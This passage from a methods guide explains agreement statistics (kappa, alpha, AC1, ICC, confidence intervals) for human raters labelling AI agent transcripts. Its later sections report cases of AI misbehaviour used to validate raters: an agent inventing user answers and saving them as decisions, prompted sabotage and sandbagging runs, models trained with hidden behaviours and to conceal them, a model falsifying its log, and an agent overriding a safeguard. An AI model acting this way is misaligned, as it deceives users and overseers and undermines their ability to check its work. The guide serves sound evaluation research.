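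Krippendorff's alpha can use any transcript with at least two ratings. Its formula works with disagreement:

α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ

Dₒ is the average distance between two labels for the same transcript, and Dₑ is the average distance between any two labels in the whole data set. Each transcript counts toward Dₒ in proportion to its number of ratings. In the simplest version, the distance is 0 for identical labels and 1 for different ones. On the six transcripts, Dₒ is 0.483 and Dₑ is 0.607, so alpha is 0.204.

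Krippendorff's alpha is a little higher than Fleiss' kappa here because it corrects for small samples. Its expected agreement is the chance that two labels drawn at random from all the ratings match, when the first label is not put back before the second is drawn. A label therefore cannot match itself, and the expected agreement falls from 0.413 to 0.393. With 30 transcripts and the same mix of ratings, alpha would be 0.182 and its difference from kappa would hardly matter.

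In *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data*, Zapf, Castell and colleagues (2016) tested Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha on simulated ratings of 100 items. They deleted half the ratings at random in each of three set-ups. Alpha stayed within 1% of the true value in all three, while Fleiss' kappa, calculated after discarding incomplete items, was 24% to 26% too low. Zapf and colleagues point out that this result depends on the ratings being missing at random. If raters skip the transcripts they find confusing, the remaining ratings come mostly from easy cases and alpha will be too high.

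For the same reason, a team should not enter "cannot tell" as a missing rating. If it did, the score would leave out real disagreements between raters about whether a record contains enough evidence.

Alpha also allows some disagreements to count for less than others. In the example, "partly followed" lies between the other two labels, but Fleiss' kappa counts a split between "followed" and "partly followed" the same as one between "followed" and "not followed". If the team sets the distance between "partly followed" and either neighbour at 0.5, and keeps 1 for the two extremes, then Dₒ is 0.367, Dₑ is 0.487 and alpha rises to 0.248. Squaring the distances, as alpha does for numerical scores, reduces the weight of partial disagreements to 0.25 and raises alpha to 0.279.

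These choices can greatly change the result. In a case study by Zapf and colleagues, four pathologists rated 50 breast cancer biopsies on several measures, including a growth rate with ten ordered levels. Alpha for the growth rate was 0.20 when the calculation ignored the order of the levels and 0.81 when it included it, presumably because the pathologists often chose neighbouring levels. Including the order raised alpha by between 0.12 and 0.27 for the other five ordered measures.

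The higher figure is appropriate if the categories are ordered and near misses are less serious. But a category such as "cannot tell" has no place on the scale, and putting it in the middle would make a lack of evidence look like partial compliance. Artstein and Poesio also warn that alpha is hard to interpret because its value for the same labels changes with the distances chosen. The team should therefore fix the distances before it sees the ratings. With only two raters, a weighted form of Cohen's kappa also weights disagreements by distance, while keeping each rater's probabilities separate.

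### Other assumptions about chance

Fleiss' kappa and alpha estimate chance agreement from the labels that raters used. If nearly all the labels fall in one category, this estimate is very high, and kappa can be low even though the raters hardly ever disagree. Two other statistics avoid this problem by defining chance agreement differently.

Prevalence-adjusted kappa, also called PABAK or Brennan–Prediger kappa, assumes that a random rater would choose each of the k categories equally often, so the expected agreement is 1/k. With two categories, the formula reduces to 2Pₒ − 1, which is just the percentage agreement on another scale. For the six transcripts, with three categories, prevalence-adjusted kappa is (0.517 − 0.333) / (1 − 0.333) = 0.275.

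Its weakness is that a team can raise the score by adding a category that nobody uses. If the rubric in the example had also offered "not applicable" and no rater had chosen it, the expected agreement would have dropped to 0.25 and the score would have risen to 0.356, even with the same labels. Fleiss' kappa would have stayed at 0.176.

The other statistic is AC1, from Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*. Gwet assumes that raters guess only when they don't know the answer, and that agreement is due to chance only when at least one of the two raters has guessed. The data don't show which ratings were guesses, so he estimates their frequency from how evenly the labels spread across the categories. With two categories, if p is the share of ratings in one of them, the calculation goes as follows:

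1. When at least one rater guesses, the two agree half the time.
2. The probability that at least one of them guesses is roughly 4p(1 − p), which is 1 when the labels split evenly and 0 when they all fall in one category.
3. The expected agreement is the product of the two, 2p(1 − p).

For k categories, the same reasoning gives Pₑ = Σⱼ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) / (k − 1). For the six transcripts, Pₑ is 0.587 / 2 = 0.293, and AC1 is 0.316.

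Gwet shows that, if raters do behave this way, AC1 comes close to the true agreement when a trait is very common or very rare. But step 2 makes a strong assumption. If raters sorted an even mix of followed and not-followed transcripts without mistakes, their labels would split evenly, and the method would count every pair of ratings as including a guess. (AC1 would still be 1, because they agreed on everything.) Gwet's model also treats every rating that is not a guess as correct, but the five raters who went by the tone of closing messages were not guessing and were wrong half the time. Unused categories are a problem for AC1 too, since an unused "not applicable" would raise it to 0.40.

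The four statistics start from the same labels and the same observed agreement of 0.517:

| Statistic | What it means by chance | Expected agreement | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fleiss' kappa | Drawing two labels from the pool, with the first put back | 0.413 | 0.176 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, unordered | Drawing two labels from the pool, with the first kept out | 0.393 | 0.204 |
| Prevalence-adjusted kappa | Choosing among three equally likely labels | 0.333 | 0.275 |
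| AC1 | Guessing on some transcripts and knowing the answer on the rest | 0.293 | 0.316 |

A team that calculated all four statistics and published the highest could nearly double its score. Teams should choose a statistic in advance and publish the table of counts with the result, so that readers can calculate the others.

### Numerical scores

Some rubrics ask for a number, such as the severity of a deception from 0 to 10. Fleiss' kappa would treat a 7 and an 8 as a complete disagreement, so the usual choice is the intraclass correlation (ICC), which divides up the variance of the scores:

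ICC = variance between transcripts / (variance between transcripts + variance between ratings of the same transcript)

The ICC has no separate term for chance, but its zero point plays the same role. It is zero when two scores for the same transcript are no more alike than scores for different transcripts. Alpha with squared distances compares variances in a very similar way.

There are several versions of the ICC, and they can give different results for the same scores, so readers need to know which one a paper used. Suppose rater A gives four transcripts 2, 4, 6 and 8, while rater B gives them 4, 6, 8 and 10. The consistency version ignores the constant two-point difference, so it is 1. The absolute-agreement version includes it. The variance between transcripts is 6.67 and the difference in strictness adds a variance of 2, so the result is 6.67 / 8.67 = 0.77. Consistency is enough if the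 team only wants to rank transcripts by severity, but a team that acts on every score above 7 needs absolute agreement, because B scores two of these transcripts above 7 and A scores only one.

Papers also differ in whether they report the reliability of one rater or of the average of several raters' scores. A single-rater ICC of 0.5 becomes 0.83 for the average of five raters, because their individual errors partly cancel. The higher figure applies only if five people will score every transcript. A team that calibrates with five raters and then assigns one rater to each remaining transcript should report 0.5.

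### How uncertain the score is

A kappa from six transcripts says little about the thousands that the team did not rate. A confidence interval shows how far the score might have differed with another sample of transcripts, and the safest general way to get one is the bootstrap, which imitates drawing new samples by reusing the one at hand:

1. Draw N transcripts at random from the N in the sample, putting each one back before the next draw. Some will appear twice or more and others not at all. Every transcript keeps all its ratings.
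2. Calculate kappa for the new set, including a new Pₑ.
3. Repeat at least 1,000 times, sort the results and cut off the lowest and highest 2.5%. The range that remains is the 95% interval.

Two possible draws from the example show how much one transcript can affect kappa. If transcript 4, the unanimous one, is drawn twice and transcript 3 is left out, kappa is 0.32. If transcript 3 is drawn twice and transcript 4 is left out, kappa is 0.01.

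The resampling has to draw whole transcripts because the five ratings of one transcript are not independent. If a transcript's log is ambiguous, all five raters face the same ambiguity, and if it shows an obvious breach, they will probably all see it. The team has 30 ratings but only six transcripts from which to estimate how hard transcripts are to judge. Resampling single ratings would treat the sample as larger than it is and make the interval too narrow.

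Zapf and colleagues found a version of this error in a procedure that Krippendorff had proposed for alpha. The procedure draws from a table of paired labels without regard to which item each pair came from. In simulations with 100 items, the resulting 95% intervals typically contained the true value only about 60% of the time. The procedure also keeps the expected disagreement fixed from one draw to the next, which may have contributed to the low coverage. When Zapf and colleagues drew whole items instead, the intervals for both alpha and Fleiss' kappa contained the true value close to 95% of the time.

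By the same logic, a team that ran each task ten times and rated all ten transcripts should resample whole tasks. The interval accounts only for the choice of transcripts, so it doesn't show how agreement would change with five different raters.

Another reason many published confidence intervals for Fleiss' kappa are too narrow is that they use a formula Fleiss and two colleagues published in 1979, according to *Large-Sample Variance of Fleiss Generalized Kappa* (Gwet, 2020). The formula assumes that raters agree no more than chance predicts, so it is suitable for testing whether kappa is above zero but not for estimating how precise kappa is. Software packages such as SPSS adopted it, and researchers have used it for confidence intervals ever since.

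Gwet offers a replacement that a team can work out without simulation. For each transcript, Eᵢ = Σⱼ pⱼnᵢⱼ/n is the expected agreement evaluated on that transcript alone. The transcript's contribution to kappa is then

κᵢ* = (Pᵢ − Pₑ)/(1 − Pₑ) − 2(1 − κ)(Eᵢ − Pₑ)/(1 − Pₑ)

and the variance of kappa is

Σᵢ (κᵢ* − κ)² / [N(N − 1)]

In the example, the six contributions are 0.43, 0.09, −0.25, 0.66, 0.03 and 0.09. They average 0.176, as they should, and the variance is 0.0173. The standard error is the square root of that, 0.132. Multiplying by 2.57, the appropriate value of Student's t for six transcripts, gives an interval from −0.16 to 0.51. The raters might agree less often than chance predicts, or they might achieve half of the possible agreement beyond it. The 1979 formula would have given −0.02 to 0.37. (Gwet's formula is itself an approximation that improves with larger samples, and six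 transcripts are very few.)

### How many transcripts to rate

Teams often rate about 30 transcripts to check agreement, and Gwet's simulation shows how precisely a sample of that size estimates kappa in favourable conditions. He created 3,500 items with ratings from seven raters in five equally common categories, and a true kappa of 0.56. He drew 100,000 samples of each size. With 30 items, the variance averaged 0.00284, which gives an interval of about ±0.11, so a typical interval would run from 0.44 to 0.66. Intervals from Gwet's formula contained the true value 94.5% of the time, compared with 56.1% for those from the 1979 formula. The interval was about ±0.21 with ten items and ±0.08 with 50.

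If a team rated 30 transcripts and each row of counts from the six-transcript example occurred five times, kappa would still be 0.176 and the interval would run from 0.06 to 0.29. Narrowing the interval to ±0.05 would take about 135 transcripts. Its width is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of transcripts, so halving the width takes four times as many.

Having fewer raters and fewer categories usually widens kappa's confidence interval. The smallest samples that Zapf and colleagues examined had 50 items. For the four pathologists, the three judgements used in treatment decisions had two or three categories, and kappa ranged from 0.66 to 0.88, with bootstrap intervals 0.29 to 0.35 wide. By the square-root rule, these intervals would be about 0.37 to 0.45 wide with 30 items, or roughly ±0.2, so the team could not tell a kappa of 0.5 from one of 0.7.

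Rare categories require even larger samples. *Inter-rater agreement of CDC criteria and ASEPSIS score* describes a planned study in which three raters would judge whether wounds from caesarean sections had become infected. Estimating an expected kappa of 0.5 to within 0.2 either way required at least 102 patients. About 9% of patients were expected to have a minor or moderate infection and 1% a severe one, so a sample of 30 would have contained about three infections. A small sample of AI transcripts would likewise contain few cases of a rare kind of misconduct on which to measure agreement.

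Weighted statistics on ordered categories usually have no simple formula for the sample size, so *A comprehensive guide to study the agreement and reliability* recommends simulation. The team guesses how common each category will be and how well the raters will agree, generates many artificial data sets of a given size, and checks how often the interval is narrow enough. The guesses can come from a pilot round. In the guide's example, there are between five and eight observers, the assumed weighted kappa is 0.75, and the interval must be less than 0.20 wide.

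### Choosing a statistic

The choice of statistic depends first on the form of the ratings and then on which raters the team wants the result to apply to. Zapf and colleagues suggest Krippendorff's alpha for anyone who wants one statistic for every case. This is sensible for transcript review, where ratings are often missing and categories are sometimes ordered. When the ratings are complete and the categories are unordered, Fleiss' kappa gives nearly the same result, and readers are more likely to recognise it.

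| Ratings | Statistic | Main caution |
|---|---|---|
| Unordered categories, the same number of ratings for every transcript | Fleiss' kappa | Many software packages calculate its interval with the 1979 formula. |
| Unordered categories, two fixed raters who will also do the remaining work | Cohen's kappa | A difference in strictness lowers the expected agreement and can raise the score. |
| Some ratings missing | Krippendorff's alpha | The score is too high if raters skipped the hard transcripts. |
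| Ordered categories | Krippendorff's alpha with distances, or weighted Cohen's kappa for two fixed raters | The result depends on the distances, so the team has to set them in advance. |
| Nearly all labels in one category | Fleiss' kappa or alpha, with AC1 or prevalence-adjusted kappa beside it | AC1 and prevalence-adjusted kappa rise when the rubric contains unused categories. |
| Numerical scores | Intraclass correlation | The team has to state whether it measures consistency or absolute agreement, and for one rater or an average. |

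## Interpreting an agreement score

A kappa of 0.5 means raters achieved half of the possible agreement beyond chance. Many researchers use a scale published in 1977 to decide whether that is good enough.

### The Landis and Koch scale

Landis and Koch (1977), in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*, gave each range of kappa a label:

| Label | Lowest kappa that earns it |
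|---|---|
| Almost perfect | 0.81 |
| Substantial | 0.61 |
| Moderate | 0.41 |
| Fair | 0.21 |
| Slight | 0 |
| Poor | Any negative value |

Landis and Koch called these divisions "clearly arbitrary" and offered them as benchmarks for discussing one example, in which two neurologists sorted patients' records into four classes ranging from certain multiple sclerosis to doubtful or none. Landis and Koch did not base any cut-off on the consequences of a wrong diagnosis, and a team auditing AI systems has no particular reason to adopt the same ones.

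Even in the original example, the label depends on the choice of statistic. The two neurologists gave the same diagnosis to 64 of the 149 Winnipeg patients. Cohen's kappa for their diagnoses is 0.21, which counts as fair, while the pooled version is 0.18, which counts as slight. The pooled version is lower because the Winnipeg neurologist diagnosed multiple sclerosis as certain much more often than his colleague did.

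The number of categories also affects kappa. Suppose two raters are each right 85% of the time, their mistakes are independent and the categories are equally common. Their kappa is 0.49 (moderate) with two categories and 0.66 (substantial) with five, although their accuracy is the same in both cases.

Other conventions are stricter. In *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues (2025) had people judge whether chatbots behaved in humanlike ways. They follow a convention that treats a Krippendorff's alpha below 0.67 as poor. Their raters reached 0.616 on whether a chatbot claimed to have a personal history, which is poor by that convention but substantial on the Landis and Koch scale.

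A label also hides how uncertain the score is. According to the handbook chapter *Benchmarking Inter-Rater Reliability Coefficients*, every well-known scale treats 0.50 as moderate, yet a score of 0.50 from two raters sorting ten items into two categories is not significantly different from zero. The chapter proposes choosing the highest label that the true value has more than a 95% chance of reaching. If kappa is 0.65 with a standard error of 0.10, the true value has roughly a 69% chance of being above 0.60, where "substantial" begins, and a 99% chance of being above 0.40, where "moderate" begins. The score would therefore be labelled "moderate".

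This is an improvement, but the cut-offs remain arbitrary. It makes more sense for a team to set its own minimum score in advance, based on what it will do with the labels. If one rater's flag is enough to delay a model's release, the team needs to know how often a second rater would have confirmed it. If the team only wants a rough ranking of models, it can accept more disagreement about individual sessions.

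### How rarity changes kappa

Suppose two raters each flag two transcripts out of 100, and they choose different ones. They disagree on those four and agree on the other 96. Another two raters also agree on 96, but they both flag the same 48 and both leave another 48 unflagged. Of the remaining four, each rater flags two that the other doesn't.

| | Rare behaviour | Common behaviour |
|---|---|---|
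| Both raters flag | 0 | 48 |
| Only one rater flags | 4 | 4 |
| Neither flags | 96 | 48 |
| Agreement | 96% | 96% |
| Cohen's kappa | −0.02 | 0.92 |
| Prevalence-adjusted kappa | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| AC1 | 0.96 | 0.92 |

Feinstein and Cicchetti (1990), in *High agreement but low Kappa*, called this kind of result a paradox. Gwet likewise considers kappa unduly low when raters agree almost perfectly. In a less extreme example from *Clinicians are right not to like Cohen's κ*, two rheumatologists check 46 radiographs for signs of disease progression and agree on 38. Kappa is 0.63 if they see progression in about 37% of the radiographs, but only about 0.45 if they see it in 80%.

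Critics also object that, among pairs of raters who agree equally often, Cohen's kappa is higher when the two raters differ in strictness. *A formal proof of a paradox associated with Cohen's kappa* (2010) proves this effect.

Defenders of kappa reply that the raters of the rare behaviour have shown no shared ability to find it. Each rater flagged two of the 100 transcripts, so their 96% agreement is the lowest possible. Raters who each picked two transcripts at random would also have no flags in common about 96% of the time. Vach and Gerke, in *Gwet’s AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen’s kappa*, also object to replacing kappa with AC1, because the two statistics compare observed agreement with conceptually different things and respond to prevalence in completely different ways. In the table, AC1 is higher for the raters who never flagged the same transcript than for the raters who had 48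 flagged transcripts in common.

The defenders are right about what the data show, but four flags are also too few to establish that the raters have no shared ability. When each rater flags two transcripts, kappa can take only three values: −0.02 if no flags coincide, 0.49 if one does and 1 if both do. One shared flag could therefore have moved these raters' agreement from "poor" to "moderate".

The same two raters can also get very different kappas in different samples. Suppose each flags 90% of the sessions that contain a behaviour and 5% of those that don't, and they make their mistakes independently.

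| Sessions with the behaviour | Agreement | Kappa | Prevalence-adjusted kappa | One rater's flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 86% | 0.72 | 0.73 | 95% |
| 10% | 90% | 0.56 | 0.79 | 67% |
| 1% | 90% | 0.13 | 0.81 | 15% |

The raters are equally skilled in all three rows, so kappa, which drops to 0.13, does not measure their skill. But in the bottom row 85% of a rater's flags are false alarms, and anyone relying on the flags needs to know this. The prevalence-adjusted score rises as the flags become less trustworthy. Kappa describes how well the labels separate the sessions in one sample, so a team can't apply it to a sample where the behaviour is much rarer.

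A simpler figure that both sides should accept is how often a second rater confirms the first one's flag. In the example of 100 transcripts, it is 0% for the rare behaviour and 96% for the common one. Teams can also calculate how often the second rater agrees with leaving a session unflagged, and publish both figures.

### Rare behaviours in two AI studies

For the study of humanlike behaviour, Ibrahim and colleagues hired 37 professional raters to label 924 messages from four chatbots that are now old. Three people judged whether a given behaviour was present in each message. The researchers had deliberately included extra examples of rare behaviours, but some were still scarce. Two of the thirteen behaviours got almost the same alpha for opposite reasons:

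| | Explicit reference to a human–AI relationship | Empathy |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 95.57% | 55.57% |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.101 | 0.111 |
| Ratings of "present" (implied) | about 2.5% | about half |
| "Present" ratings that another rater would confirm (implied) | about 12% | just over half |

The published agreement and alpha imply the figures in the last two rows. For empathy, the labels split almost evenly, so rarity can't explain the low score. The raters agreed only slightly more often than they would have by chance. References to a relationship were rare, and Ibrahim and colleagues point out that such an imbalance can lower alpha even when raw agreement is high. But when one rater saw such a reference, another would confirm it only about one time in eight, so the low score also reflects real disagreement. The 96% agreement came almost entirely from messages in which nobody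 saw one.

Using alpha instead of Fleiss' kappa would not have avoided the dispute, because the two would be nearly identical for these ratings. This is despite James (2026) rating kappa as highly sensitive to imbalance and alpha as moderately sensitive in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement statistics for language data.

*Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (Nepal, Soh and colleagues, 2027) audited a GPT-4o agent that had guided people through four days of reflection on their careers. Two human coders practised on 40 turns, revised the codebook, then independently coded 100 new turns by the agent and 100 by participants. Ten of the twelve fields reached a kappa of at least 0.65. The exceptions were "challenge", where the agent raises a doubt that the participant had not raised, and "insight", where participants draw a conclusion about themselves from experience.

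Nepal and colleagues attribute both exceptions to rarity and add prevalence-adjusted scores for them. Rarity does not fully explain the exceptions, because advice from the agent was about as rare as insight in the study's larger sample (8% of the agent's turns, against 8.6% of participants' turns), and the coders still reached an agreement score of 0.65 on it. The counts below are approximate and derived from the published scores for 100 turns.

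| Code | Both coders marked | Only one marked | Kappa | Prevalence-adjusted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenge | 2 | 7 | 0.34 | 0.86 |
| Insight | 9 | 12 | 0.54 | 0.76 |
| Advice | 4 | 4 | 0.65 | 0.92 |

Coders marked advice and challenge about equally often in these 100 turns, so the difference in kappa comes from their disagreements. Validation (praise and reassurance), a common code, had an ordinary kappa and a prevalence-adjusted score of 0.72, and the adjusted score for challenge is higher than that. A reader who saw only the adjusted scores would think challenge was one of the more reliable codes, even though the coders agreed on only about two of the nine turns that either of them marked.

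Whether this matters depends on the claim. The agent had instructions to ask "gently challenging" questions, and Nepal and colleagues found a challenge in only 1.2% of its turns. The claim that challenges were uncommon seems safe, because counting every turn that either coder marked still gives only 9%. They also report that 45% of participants received at least one challenge. This figure is less secure, because a single turn can determine whether a participant is counted.

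### Why raters disagree

A low agreement score doesn't show what caused the disagreement. The raters may have been careless, the rubric unclear, or the case borderline, or the record may not have contained the answer. Each cause needs a different remedy, so it is worth checking which one applies before rewriting the rubric or replacing the raters.

| Possible cause | Check | Result that supports it |
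|---|---|---|
| Careless rating | The same person labels some transcripts again later, without seeing the earlier labels. | The rater changes labels on easy transcripts as well as hard ones. |
| Unclear rubric | Raters write down their reasons, and someone compares them. | Raters rely on the same evidence but define the behaviour differently. |
| Borderline case | More people label the same transcript. | Opinion stays divided among people who interpret the rule the same way. |
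| Missing evidence | Raters label the transcript again with a fuller record. | They agree once they have seen the missing part. |

Re-rating gives an estimate of how much disagreement carelessness can explain. If a rater makes random slips on 10% of yes-or-no labels, two sets of labels from that person will differ on about 18% of transcripts. Two people who slip equally often but otherwise agree will also differ on about 18%. If they actually differ on 30%, something besides carelessness must be involved. (The gap between the two sessions has to be long enough for the rater to forget the first label.)

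The neurologists in Landis and Koch's example reviewed their own patients' records without seeing their earlier diagnoses, which is a good design for this check. But the published table contains only the later diagnoses, so it doesn't show how often either neurologist changed a diagnosis.

Carelessness can also raise agreement. James warns that tight deadlines encourage superficial judgements and may inflate agreement. If all the raters skim a long log and mark "no problem found", agreement will be high. Paying a flat rate per transcript encourages skimming, because the raters who read most carefully earn the least per hour.

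When a rubric is unclear, disagreements often run in one direction. The Winnipeg neurologist diagnosed certain multiple sclerosis in 33 of the Winnipeg patients whom his colleague considered probable cases, while the reverse happened five times. Merging the two classes raises agreement from 43% to 68% and kappa from 0.21 to 0.33. Much of the disagreement was therefore about how sure a doctor should be before choosing "certain", and a written definition might have reduced it. Raters can also find gaps in a rubric by discussing their disagreements. Four experts annotated the same 100 sentences in a pilot for *TDMSci* (2021), a collection of labelled sentences from scientific papers, and found ambiguities and omissions in the guidelines when they discussed their differences.

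Problems with the instructions can be easy to overlook. Ibrahim and colleagues told their raters that they would be reading a conversation between two people, then asked them to look for references to a relationship between a human and an AI. Some raters may have been unsure how to rate a message in which one speaker claimed to be a chatbot. Written reasons from the raters would have shown whether this confusion contributed to the low alpha.

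The coders in the career study may have lacked evidence they needed. Nepal and colleagues say that the hardest judgement in their codebook was whether a doubt came from the agent or the participant. Their coders saw each turn with only the two turns before it. If a participant had mentioned the same worry ten turns earlier, the coders could not have known, so each had to make an assumption. Showing them the whole session for the seven disputed turns would reveal whether they disagreed about the definition or had made different assumptions about the earlier turns.

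### More than one defensible label

Some disagreements remain even when raters read carefully and have a clear rubric and a complete record. Suppose an agent reports that it "tested the main features" after running three of five tests. One rater may consider this a fair summary and another an exaggeration, and both may have good reasons. A majority vote would produce a single label but hide that the other label was also defensible.

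*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) separates the variation in human ratings into three sources: raters interpret an item differently, they make mistakes, and they have to choose one label even when they think several are reasonable. The paper calls all the labels a rater considers reasonable a response set. Raters who hold the same view of an item can still disagree because each has to pick one label from the set.

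Suppose 60% of raters say that the agent exaggerated and 40% say that it didn't. Every rater could be sure of their answer. Or 40% could be sure that it exaggerated, 20% could be sure that it didn't, and the other 40% could think both answers are reasonable and choose between them at random. If raters must choose one answer, the results are the same in both cases. Guerdan and colleagues prove that, even if no rater makes a mistake, a team can recover the response sets (the answers each rater considers reasonable) from forced choices only when each possible response set has its own option on the form.

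A simple remedy is to let raters tick every label they consider reasonable, or to add a "both are defensible" option to the form. This option should be separate from "cannot tell", which is for missing evidence. Raters who choose "both are defensible" should have to state the case for each label.

In simulations by Guerdan and colleagues, one rating per item on a form that let raters express this kind of doubt was as useful for choosing between automated judges as three ratings on a form that forced a choice. A single rating was still unreliable for classifying individual items, since on 30% of them it led to a different decision from the one implied by the whole population of raters.

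Their test on real data is less direct. They used an existing collection of online comments in which "not toxic" and "hard to say" were merged, so they had to assume how many of the raters who gave either answer would also have accepted "toxic". The ranking of the automated judges changed with that assumption. This is good evidence that merging the two answers loses important information, but it doesn't show what the raters would have chosen if allowed several labels.

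This argument does not excuse every low score. Whether an agent opened fifty files separately has one right answer, so raters who disagree about it with the log in front of them have made a mistake or interpreted the instruction differently. Several labels are more often defensible for judgements of degree, such as whether a summary was misleading or a tone was too flattering. James suggests keeping the full spread of labels for these instead of reducing it to a single "ground truth". A team can still act on the result, for example by investigating any session that at least a third of its raters consider deceptive.

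### What to report

James recommends publishing a confidence interval with every agreement score, along with the rater design, any missing ratings and how common each label was. A p-value can't replace the interval because it indicates whether agreement differs from chance, not how precisely it was measured. A large study can get a tiny p-value even for a kappa of 0.1. James also cites a review of 591 language datasets, which found that quality control was inconsistent and that many papers reported kappas without accounting for label imbalance, sample size or the raters' expertise.

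For a transcript review, a reader needs the following:

- **Task:** the rubric, the unit that raters judged, and which parts of the record they saw.
- **Raters:** how many there were, their expertise and training, how the team paid them, and whether they worked independently. If different people rated different transcripts, the report should say how the team assigned them.
- **Sample:** how the team chose the transcripts, how many it used to measure agreement, and whether anyone had used them to revise the rubric. A team that added extra examples of a rare behaviour should state how many, because this changes kappa.
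- **Counts:** how often each rater used each label, including "cannot tell", and how many ratings are missing and why. For two raters, the full table of one person's labels against the other's takes little space.
- **Agreement:** the exact statistic, its confidence interval and the percentage agreement, separately for each behaviour. An average over thirteen behaviours can conceal one on which raters hardly agreed at all.
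- **Disagreements:** which categories raters confused, a few examples with their reasons, and how the team settled on final labels.
- **Accuracy:** any comparison with evidence independent of the ratings, or a statement that there was none. Oversimplified or biased guidelines can also produce high agreement, as James points out.

For the rare behaviour in the earlier example, the core of such a report would fit in a few lines:

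Two raters independently labelled 100 randomly chosen transcripts, with access to the full tool-call logs. Each rater flagged two transcripts, and they had no flagged transcripts in common. Agreement was 96% and Cohen's kappa was −0.02. Four flags are too few to show whether the raters can identify this behaviour consistently. We did not check the labels against independent evidence.

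## Testing whether raters are right

A team can measure how often raters are right by having them label sessions whose correct labels it already knows. Those labels can come from tool-call logs, planted cases, models trained to misbehave, or later investigation, but none of these sources is fully reliable.

### Sources of correct labels

A log is the best source for checking what an agent did. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* describes an agent that had to interview a user and save the answers for other agents to rely on. The question tool was broken and returned sixteen empty replies. The agent made up an answer each time and saved it as the user's decision. A rater who saw only the agent's summary would have had no reason to object, but the empty replies in the log prove that the answers were made up.

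Someone still has to turn the log into a label. Shin counts a session as compliant if its compliance score is at least 0.9, so a session can contain a breach and still pass. Missing entries are harder to interpret than recorded ones. The researchers who studied coding agents chose not to measure laziness, partly because they found it hard to prove that an agent had neglected something. Because a log can't show whether an agent used the files it opened, Shin planted errors in them. An agent that reports the errors has almost certainly read the files, but an agent that misses them may have read the files poorly. A model with enough access can also falsify its own log, as the Hugging Face incident showed.

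When a team plants a case, it knows the correct label because it arranged the behaviour. Most of the misbehaviour in the MALT dataset was planted. METR collected 1,505 runs in which it had instructed models to sabotage tasks, refuse them or give up, all without getting caught. It found only 103 runs in which a model had cheated unprompted. METR warns that the prompted examples are often obvious and that models could be subtler. It found no severe sandbagging in the unprompted runs, so the dataset can't show how much harder real cases would be to detect.

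The mix of obvious and subtle cases can greatly change a rater's score. Suppose a rater catches 90% of obvious cases and 30% of subtle ones. If 80% of the planted cases are obvious, the rater will catch 78% of all planted cases. If only 20% of real cases are obvious, the same rater will catch 42% of all real cases.

Planted cases can also contain accidental clues. METR used Claude 3.7 Sonnet for all the prompted sandbagging runs, while the dataset covers 21 models. A rater could score well by recognising that model's style, so a test needs clean sessions from the same model on the same tasks.

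Clean cases can be too easy as well. In a teaching example from HealthKnowledge, a public health education site, the makers of an HIV test try it on 10,000 infected people and on 10,000 nuns who deny having any risk factors. The test is right about all but ten people in each group. But the nuns don't represent the people who would normally take such a test, just as sessions in which an agent did nothing remotely questionable don't represent ordinary work.

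Another approach is to train the behaviour into a model. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) created 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and trained them not to confess. The team knows what each model tends to do, but doesn't have a label for whether it did so in each session. For example, some models give only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, and treat everyone else normally. A rater who reads such a model's conversation with someone else and reports no problem is right about that session, even though the model has the behaviour.

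How the team trains the model also affects how hard the behaviour is to find. Sheshadri and colleagues had an AI investigator question each model and submit ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. On average, one of the guesses was right in 51% of attempts on the easiest group of models, which had learned the behaviour from documents describing it. This fell to 22% for the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and had stronger training against confessing. Nobody knows which group is closer to a model that develops a problem by itself. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that narrow training like theirs may make a model easier to audit. They also left the original model's quirks in place, so an auditor may get no credit for reporting a real problem that wasn't the implanted one.

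People can take this kind of test only once, because they know the answer afterwards. In an earlier exercise that Sheshadri and colleagues describe, three of four human teams found the hidden objective, but four teams are too few to estimate a detection rate.

Labels for deception are especially uncertain. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, meaning a systematic attempt to cause a false belief to achieve something. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice may have learned only a reflex, like an opossum playing dead. A model that lies while playing a secret service agent may be writing fiction, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro added descriptions of its own posture and steady voice when it played this part. A prompt can also change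 what a model believes. When a prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different model, Gemini was very hard to convince otherwise, so its false statements about its identity may have been sincere.

If a model writes in its reasoning that it intends to deceive someone, it is fairly safe to label the transcript deceptive. But a team that relies on such statements will label deception as honest whenever the model doesn't state its intent.

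Later investigators can gather evidence that the raters never had by rerunning the code, comparing the session with others or asking the user. After the sixteen empty replies, the user asked where the answers had come from, and the agent admitted inventing them. METR used other methods to find a few obvious cheating runs that its automated monitors had missed. Users' reactions can be misleading, though. Some coding users retracted their complaints, and one kept working with an agent that had repeatedly overridden a safeguard. Continuing to work with it may have been a form of consent.

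Investigations usually begin with a suspicion, which makes raters look better than they are. Suppose 100 sessions contain misbehaviour and raters flag 60 of them. If the team investigates only flagged sessions, it will confirm the 60 and never learn of the other 40, so the raters will appear to have caught everything. To measure the misses, the team also has to investigate a random sample of unflagged sessions.

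### Hits, misses and thresholds

Once the team has sessions in which it knows whether the behaviour occurred, it can check a rater's labels against the known answers. Suppose it uses 100 sessions with the behaviour and 100 without.

| | Behaviour present | Behaviour absent |
|---|---|---|
| Rater flags the session | 60 hits | 5 false alarms |
| Rater doesn't flag it | 40 misses | 95 correct passes |

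The rater's sensitivity is 60% (60 hits out of 100), and the specificity is 95% (95 correct passes out of 100). If the rater may answer "cannot tell", those answers need their own row, because dropping them would raise both figures if the rater used that answer for the hard cases.

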